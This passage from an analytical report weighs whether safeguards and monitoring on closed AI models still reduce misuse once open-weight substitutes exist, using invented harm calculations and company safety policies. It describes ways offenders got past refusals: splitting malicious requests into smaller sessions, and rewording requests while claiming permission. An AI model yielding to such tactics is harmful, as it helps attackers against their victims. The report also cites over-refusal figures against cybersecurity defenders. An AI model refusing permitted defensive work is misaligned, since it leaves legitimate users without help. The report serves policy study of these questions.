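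The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures cover only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse. Guru and colleagues did not follow the hackers after the bans or count attacks that other organisations used the findings to stop.

Some of the missing data on outcomes would be fairly easy to collect. Anthropic could ask the organisations it warns whether they already knew about the break-in, and whether they cancelled stolen passwords before anyone used them. It could also ask other companies how many of its published indicators matched activity on their systems.

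### What a provider stops seeing

If offenders leave a closed model, its provider loses this source of information. In one case, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design work but didn't affect the finished system. That system runs on local AI models, so Anthropic can't see how the intelligence service uses it.

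Another group, in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Within hours of a test launch that seems to have failed, its members asked Claude to help work out why. Few outsiders would normally learn about such a test so quickly. Anthropic banned the group, but its members had already built simulation tools that work offline. They may now be able to continue some of the work without any AI company learning about the next launch.

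Offenders may also learn from publicity what to avoid. Anthropic reported that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. It also said it detected coordination in a fake news network when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A careful reader could learn from these details to divide up requests and space out posts.

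There is no evidence that an offender has learned these methods from a company's report, and many offenders were already splitting up their requests. Anthropic also withholds some details, such as the techniques used in its biology cases. Still, companies face a trade-off, because detailed case reports make monitoring look more threatening and help defenders recognise an attack, but also reveal where the monitoring is weak.

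### When safeguards block defenders

Security workers often need to show a model the same code and commands that attackers use. In July 2026, OpenAI models accidentally broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team first asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse records of the attack, but safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

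This is a clear case of legitimate users switching tools, because the same people took the same task to an open-weight model after a closed one refused it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that American safeguards will send more security customers to Chinese companies. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company deeplearning.ai, describes similar refusals by Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to track how often models refuse them and plan accordingly.

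*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders. It used 2,390 requests from a competition in which students protect computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the requests, but to 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

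The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission or were defending the system, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse requests with such claims because attackers often make them as well. All three models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Campbell and colleagues also did not ask whether any of the students changed models.

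A defender who switches to an open-weight model does no direct harm, and GLM-5.2 seems to have served Hugging Face well. The indirect effects are less clear. If thousands of security workers switch, they will probably write better software and instructions for running these models, which offenders can also use.

The refusals cause this problem, not the monitoring. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that companies should make their best hacking abilities widely available on closed models, then watch for abuse and respond quickly. Saxe thinks defenders would gain more than attackers because defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a model where a dedicated team is looking for them. However, 80% of the 832 banned accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming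 agent, despite the monitoring, which counts against that last point.

A less drastic option is to make refusals more accurate. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by how much its technical content would help an attacker and how much it would help a defender, instead of banning whole topics. Anthropic also runs a programme that gives approved security workers help that it restricts for others. The programme should keep some of them on closed models, but it is less useful to a company that first discovers the restrictions during an attack.

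### Should a provider watch before it bans?

If a ban might send an offender to a private model, the provider could instead leave the account open for a while to collect more information. Whether this reduces harm depends on how much worse the private model is than the provider's, and on how much harm the provider can prevent by watching the account.

The invented scam crew from the start of the report could defraud 100 people a month with a closed model and 70 with an open-weight one. If the crew would certainly switch after a ban, watching it is better than banning it only if warnings save more than 30 of the 100 victims. If there is an even chance that the crew would give up instead, a ban leaves an average of 35 victims a month, so warnings would have to save more than 65. If the crew were certain to switch but could defraud only 20 people with the open-weight model, warnings would have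 to save more than 80. A watched offender is therefore less dangerous than a banned one only when the substitute is nearly as good, the offender is likely to use it, and someone can act on what the provider sees.

An arrest could change the calculation. Suppose watching a crew for a month leads to 30 extra victims but raises the chance of arresting the crew by 10 percentage points. If the crew would otherwise have defrauded 70 people a month for another year, the higher chance of arrest would prevent an expected 84 victims. It is not known whether watching would raise the chance by that much.

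Watching accounts before closing them can also help a provider find the rest of a group. If Anthropic had waited until it knew about both of Alibaba's pools of accounts, it might have closed them together. For this reason, it now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them rather than banning them one at a time.

The main argument against waiting is that people get hurt in the meantime. ShinyHunters affiliates could go from first access to mass theft in an afternoon, so even a day's delay might mean several more victims. Because the provider sees only part of an operation, it may not recognise a victim in time to warn them. A provider that knows about a hacker and keeps helping also becomes partly responsible for what the hacker does. It would be running something close to an undercover police operation without supervision by a court or an elected government, and some of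 the people it watched would turn out to be innocent.

A provider can reduce the danger by refusing the most harmful requests while leaving the account open. Anthropic did something like this unintentionally when its filters confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest models. From those conversations, it learned that the laboratory probably had samples of the virus. But this works only if the user stays. The operator of the biology platform responded to refusals by sending those requests to other companies' models, where Anthropic couldn't see them.

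## How much is a closed-model safeguard worth once a substitute exists?

A safeguard on a closed model still prevents some harm after an equally good open-weight model appears, because some of the people it blocks give up instead of switching. Nobody has the data to say how much harm it prevents, but a simple formula can show which missing numbers matter most and why it is risky for AI companies to relax their safeguards whenever a rival has weaker ones.

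### A formula for the harm prevented

For any group of offenders:

harm prevented = H × b × (1 − r − s × e)

- H is the harm the group would add by using the closed model if it had no safeguards.
- b is the share of the group that the safeguards block.
- r is the share of blocked offenders who get back into a closed model (re-entry).
- s is the share who move to an open-weight model (tool switching).
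- e is the harm they add with the open-weight model, as a fraction of what they would have added with the closed one.

Everyone else who is blocked stops using AI for crime.

The invented scam crew from earlier commits 100 frauds a month with a closed model, 70 with an open-weight one and 40 without AI. The closed model adds 60 frauds and the open-weight model adds 30, so e is 30/60, or 0.5. If the crew is certain to be banned and to switch, the ban prevents 60 × (1 − 0.5) = 30 frauds a month. Setting e at 0.7, because 70 is 70% of 100, would give only 18, because it would wrongly count the frauds the crew could have committed without AI as part of the open-weight model's contribution.

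The next example has three groups that would each add 100 units of harm. The numbers are invented, but they reflect the earlier evidence that novices give up most easily and states have the most alternatives.

| Group | b | r | s | e | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 49.2 |
| Skilled criminals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| States | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
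| Total | | | | | 60.7 |

The safeguards block offenders who would have added 140 units of harm, but they reduce total harm by only 60.7 units. A company that counted all 140 units as prevented would be claiming more than twice the actual reduction.

Novices account for about four-fifths of the benefit, largely because the example gives every group the same H. If novices would add only 10 units of harm, which may be more realistic for hacking, the total prevented falls to 16.4. The safeguards would then prevent less than a fifth of the harm they appear to block.

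### Better substitutes and easier switching

Open-weight models could improve until they match the closed one, so that e is 1 for every group. Switching could also become easier, so that 60% of blocked novices switch instead of 20%.

| Scenario | Novices | Skilled criminals | States | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 49.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 60.7 |
| Open-weight models catch up | 42 | 5 | 0 | 47 |
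| More novices switch | 39.6 | 10 | 1.5 | 51.1 |
| Both | 18 | 5 | 0 | 23 |

Even when open-weight models catch up completely, the safeguards keep more than three-quarters of their value, because most blocked novices still don't switch to those models. The loss is largest when the models catch up and switching also becomes easier. Catching up removes 13.7 units, and easier switching then removes another 24. If switching becomes easier while open-weight models are still poor, it removes only 9.6 units. The formula multiplies s by e, so the effect of each depends on the other.

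Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so ease of switching is probably the number to watch. It could change quickly because, as Tse and colleagues point out, ordinary users can run the uncensored models that more skilled people publish. A popular app built on such a model could make switching easier for novices without any advance in AI.

For skilled criminals, there is more to gain from preventing re-entry. Suppose better identity checks cut their re-entry rate from 40% to 10%. The harm prevented rises from 10 to only 13 if everyone who is kept out switches to an open-weight model, but to 25 if they all stop.

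The formula treats e as an average, so it would be misleading for biological weapons, where one capable person matters more than the rest of the group. It also omits the benefits of warning victims and providing evidence that helps the police, and the loss when a ban moves someone to where they can't be monitored. If offenders turn to something more harmful than the closed model, e can exceed 1 and a safeguard can make matters worse.

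### What a delay is worth

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch. If skilled criminals need a month to get an open-weight model working, those who switch lose a month of AI-assisted crime. Over a year, that would raise the harm prevented in their group from 10 units to 11.7. The gain is small and happens only once for each offender.

The capability lag causes a longer delay. If the units are monthly figures and an open-weight model takes six months to match a new closed one, the safeguards prevent 60.7 units a month during the lag and 47 a month afterwards. Over the six months, they prevent about 82 more units (6 × 13.7) than they would without the lag. Another lag begins when a better closed model comes out. Hackers may therefore always be behind, but romance scammers won't be, because they need only convincing messages.

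Defenders can also use those six months to fix flaws in software. Suppose software companies fix enough of them to cut the harm from every group by 10%. Without the repairs, 253 units of harm a month would remain with the safeguards in place and an equally good substitute available, so the repairs would prevent about 25 units a month. That is nearly twice the monthly benefit of the lag itself, and it lasts as long as the repairs make a difference.

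Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time this way. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected security companies and researchers early access to powerful hacking models so they can find flaws in widely used software. In July 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), an edition of a cybersecurity newsletter, reports that AI tools probably found them, though nobody had confirmed it.

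After flaws are found, companies must repair them and users must install the repairs. An article in Lawfare argues that restricting the models best at hacking to approved users for 90 days will probably achieve less than governments hope. It recommends tracking how many unknown flaws each new model uncovers, how serious they are and whether software makers fix them. Those figures would help show whether a delay was long enough to be useful. Delay is less useful against fraud, because banks can improve their checks but software updates can't make lonely people harder to deceive.

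Monitoring might also lengthen the lag before substitutes appear, by catching companies that train a model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.AI of building GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to the allegation. Others doubt that distillation matters so much. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said it could not explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though OpenAI would have reason to blame distillation.

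### Marginal risk and the people who don't switch

Companies and researchers often discuss these questions in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools allow. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much harm open-weight models add compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines. Tse and colleagues likewise consider an open-weight model's added risk minimal if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They note that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

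By the same reasoning, the marginal risk of removing a safeguard is the harm it now prevents, which the formula calculates. In the example, an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards lowers that figure from 60.7 to 47. It would fall to zero only if every blocked offender either re-entered or switched. The argument that a safeguard is pointless because "the open model can do it too" therefore relies on the assumption that they all would, which comparing the two models can't test.

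Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate these questions in their method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system. They divide the evidence into three stages:

- plausibility, or whether the system can do the harmful task at all;
- performance, or how well it does the task, including its cost, its reliability and its advantage over other methods;
- observed use, or whether people actually use it for that purpose.

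Tests of plausibility and performance help to estimate e, but r and s, the shares who re-enter and switch, can be estimated only from observed use. Goldstein and Sastry point out that evidence from observed use suffers from selection effects, because people try to hide misuse. Researchers therefore know most about e and least about s, even though s may now be more important.

Even e is uncertain. Goldstein and Sastry warn that when a model fails a test, it may be only because the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools. Someone who tests an open-weight model carelessly will underestimate what it can do for an offender, and so overestimate the value of a closed model's safeguards.

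Their framework covers one system at a time. To estimate displacement, researchers would have to apply it to both the closed model and its substitute, with the same kinds of offender attempting the same task on each.

### Is it already too late to restrict access?

Some security writers think the argument over safeguards is already out of date. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". Uren says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, putting less effort into export bans and strict safeguards and more into securing their own systems and those of businesses. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to the best models.

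Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was not an expert and often gave vague instructions, leaving Claude to find weaknesses and write the attack code. When a model objected, he reworded the request and said he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer.

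This case is strong evidence that safeguards can fail, but we can learn little from it about substitutes. In the formula, b is close to zero here, so the safeguards would have prevented almost nothing even if no open-weight model had existed. We also don't know what he would have done if the companies had banned him early. He might have moved to Qwen, or he might have struggled to set it up, since he was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was using for attacks.

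The same edition of Uren's newsletter contains some of the best evidence for the other side. Since 2024, an international police campaign called Operation Endgame has taken down services that criminals use to spread malicious software. SystemBC came back within three months, Bumblebee in about five and DanaBot within six. When police closed other services, some criminals moved to a password-stealing program called Rhadamanthys, until police took that down too in November 2025. This is clear displacement, but according to the security company Proofpoint, the criminals had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around new tools, and some sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with.

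Uren compares these takedowns to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. It is odd to accept this for criminal services while calling restrictions on AI models moot. An important difference, though, is that nobody can take down a downloaded model the way police could take down Rhadamanthys after criminals moved to it. Restricting closed models makes more sense if something can also be done about the substitutes, such as closing the services that sell easy access to them.

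The supply of new substitutes might also shrink. In July 2026, Uren reported that the American government was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that China was considering export controls that could cover open-weight models. Uren expected releases of highly capable open-weight models to end before long. They hadn't ended by early November, and Z.AI and Moonshot had both published stronger models since July. If releases did end, offenders would keep the models they already had, but those would fall further behind with each new closed model.

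Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos, a leading hacking model, in April. Lambert thought the release would have sped up the existing rise in attacks but not caused a sudden jump. As evidence, Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which Lambert said had reached a similar level of ability. More than a month after Z.AI published its weights, there was little public sign that much had changed.

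Many critical flaws were then disclosed in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, in what some called Black October. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the earlier argument but is now nervous about it. Lambert concedes that "fine" may understate a period of expensive and difficult repairs, but still thinks society will muddle through, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step towards harming anyone.

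The evidence from October is inconclusive. Many people who disclose flaws are defenders, so a rise in disclosures can mean software is becoming safer. The cryptocurrency industry suffered huge thefts long before AI could help with them. But a quiet month after GLM-5.3's release was also weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

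Safeguards on the closed version of Mythos may still be worthwhile even if Lambert is right that the world could absorb an open-weight version, because harm that society can survive may be worth preventing when the burden is small. Their value depends on whether they prevent enough harm to outweigh their drawbacks, including the lawful security work they obstruct.

### What happened when Fable and Mythos disappeared

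In June 2026 the American government unintentionally set up something close to an experiment. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told senior White House officials on 12 June about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable model. The White House responded by applying export controls to Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July.

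Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the government's order, according to SecureWorld. Anyone could download it free under a licence that allowed almost any use. In early tests by the security company Semgrep, it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding certain software flaws. The timing of its release gave people who think restrictions are pointless a strong example of a free substitute.

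The match was less close than it looked. SC Media UK reports that Semgrep warned its result came from one run on one dataset and covered only one class of flaw. In the later British tests described above, GLM-5.2 stalled partway through long attacks and was months behind the best closed models. In the formula, e may have been close to 1 for finding some kinds of flaw but was much lower for carrying out a whole attack.

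There is some evidence of what lawful users did. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. DeepSeek was well ahead of every other company. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music company, said losing Fable was the first time it had felt "almost like a drug", and called the episode a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative.

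But the withdrawal came less than three weeks before the end of June, so it can't explain a six-month fall. Closed models had also been getting more expensive, which gave people another reason to leave. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily because they can reach many models through one service. Most of what they use there runs on a hosting company's computers, so these figures are weak evidence about private downloads.

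The withdrawal's effect on offenders is harder to judge. While Fable and Mythos were offline, nobody could get back to them with a new or stolen account. But offenders could still use Claude Opus, ChatGPT and other closed models, and would probably have tried those before setting up GLM-5.2. And if Anthropic was right that hackers were not misusing Fable or Mythos, there was little hacking for the withdrawal to prevent.

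The episode therefore shows how quickly a substitute can appear, but not how many offenders used it. Anthropic could check its own records to see whether malicious requests to Opus rose after 12 June and fell after 1 July. Companies that host GLM-5.2 could look for the same pattern. A rise that lasted exactly as long as the withdrawal would be good evidence of displacement, though 19 days may have been too short for many people to switch models.

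### When a company may relax its safeguards

If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, a company may reasonably ask whether its own safeguards still achieve anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written rules that bear on this question, but the rules cover severe harms, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and not how closely a company must watch for everyday fraud.

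OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has the most explicit rule. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a particular area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, confirms that the *Preparedness Framework* still applies.

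Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise because the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to add protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

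Under this policy, Anthropic can defend a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models unavoidably create. If it makes this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how much weight it gave the comparison, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the published assessment.

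The policy is firmer about some dangers than others. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Some of its other promises could require stronger protections. For example, if all its competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic must match their overall protection or delay its own models.

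Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals' models as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, it describes the added risk from releasing Google's model as "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. It also acknowledges that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

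| Company | How a rival's weaker safeguards can count | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As a reason to lower its own safeguards in that area | No meaningful increase in overall risk; public announcement; safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic | As part of the case for going ahead despite high overall risk | Extra disclosure; approval by the board and the Trust if the argument is important |
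| Google | As one factor in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable | None in the clause itself |

OpenAI's first condition is the right one, but it is hard to show that it has been met. In the earlier example, removing the safeguards would still add 47 units of harm after an equally good open-weight model appeared. To show that the increase would be negligible, OpenAI would need evidence that nearly all the people it blocks would re-enter or switch, and nobody has such evidence.

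OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's would barely limit how far it could relax them after an open-weight release. Users can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any safeguard on a closed model would count as stronger. The requirement would, however, prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to match those of another closed-model company.

Google's example has a different problem, because Google infers a low added risk directly from the rival model's capability and weak protections. That inference works for a determined group that would find the other model anyway, but not for a novice who would ask only Gemini, Google's own chatbot. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, also criticises Google for relying on internal judgement. It notes that Google may involve outsiders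 "as needed", without specifying when it would do so or what they would see.

Anthropic's process makes it harder for the company to use the argument quietly, but its own board and Trust decide whether it is good enough. The policy requires outside review only in certain cases, such as when a report covers a model above a high threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

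### When every company points to the others

Safeguards could gradually decline under these rules even if every company follows them honestly. Suppose two companies have equally good closed models, and their safeguards together prevent 47 units of harm a month. One company then removes its safeguards. Most offenders blocked by the other company open an account with the first, so the remaining safeguards prevent only 5 units a month. The second company can then truthfully say that removing its own safeguards would add only 5 units.

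The result is worse if both act at once. Each expects the other to drop its safeguards and calculates that keeping its own would prevent only 5 units of harm. Together they report an added risk of 10 units, but harm rises by 47. Each one's safeguards seem useless once the other's are gone, although either could make the other's useful again by restoring its own.

The problem gets worse with more companies. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten developers that each increase the total risk by 1% in a month. Each increase looks small, but together they come to 10%. If that continued every month, the risk would more than triple in a year. A company could also stay below any limit on added risk by releasing a series of slightly more dangerous models instead of one much more dangerous model.

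Open-weight and closed developers can each justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the other. Tse and colleagues suggest that open-weight models well below the closed frontier need lighter checks than those that match or exceed it. A closed company may then cite a new open-weight model as a reason to relax its own safeguards, which makes the closed model more useful to offenders. The next open-weight model would then seem to add less risk than if the closed model were still well guarded. To avoid this, open-weight developers should compare their models with the help offenders can actually get from closed models, after refusals and bans.

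If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a closed rival, it could restore them when the rival improved its own. But an open-weight release is permanent, so a company that lowered its safeguards because of one might never have a reason to restore them.

Much depends on the baseline a company compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between a world without modern AI and the riskiest models already available. If companies use the second baseline, each new model can seem safe on its own while the total danger becomes unacceptable. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean and recommends that they specify it.

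OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed baselines to decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Under its 2026 framework, OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines help with new weapons of this kind relative to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. These baselines stop a model from seeming harmless merely because its rivals are equally dangerous. But they don't determine how much protection a dangerous model needs, so rivals' behaviour can still affect that decision.

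The companies have a reason not to use fixed baselines throughout. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. If customers then left for those competitors, the careful company would lose money and influence, and the public might be no safer. This argument is more convincing when the standard would halt a new model than when it would require monitoring an existing one. Few lawful customers would leave because a company bans fraudsters, though some would leave over refusals that obstruct their work.

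GovAI takes a middle position. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, it considers measuring the risk a model adds generally sensible, but notes that some companies now measure it against competitors' models and may lower their protections as a result. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers that a company be honest about what it can achieve alone rather than make promises it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

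Companies could make such excuses easier to spot by publishing two estimates before they relax a safeguard: the harm added if only they relaxed it, and the harm added if every company with a similar model did too. In the example of the two closed companies, the second company's estimates would be 5 and 47. The company might justify its decision with the 5, but regulators could see from the 47 what they could gain by requiring both companies to keep their safeguards.
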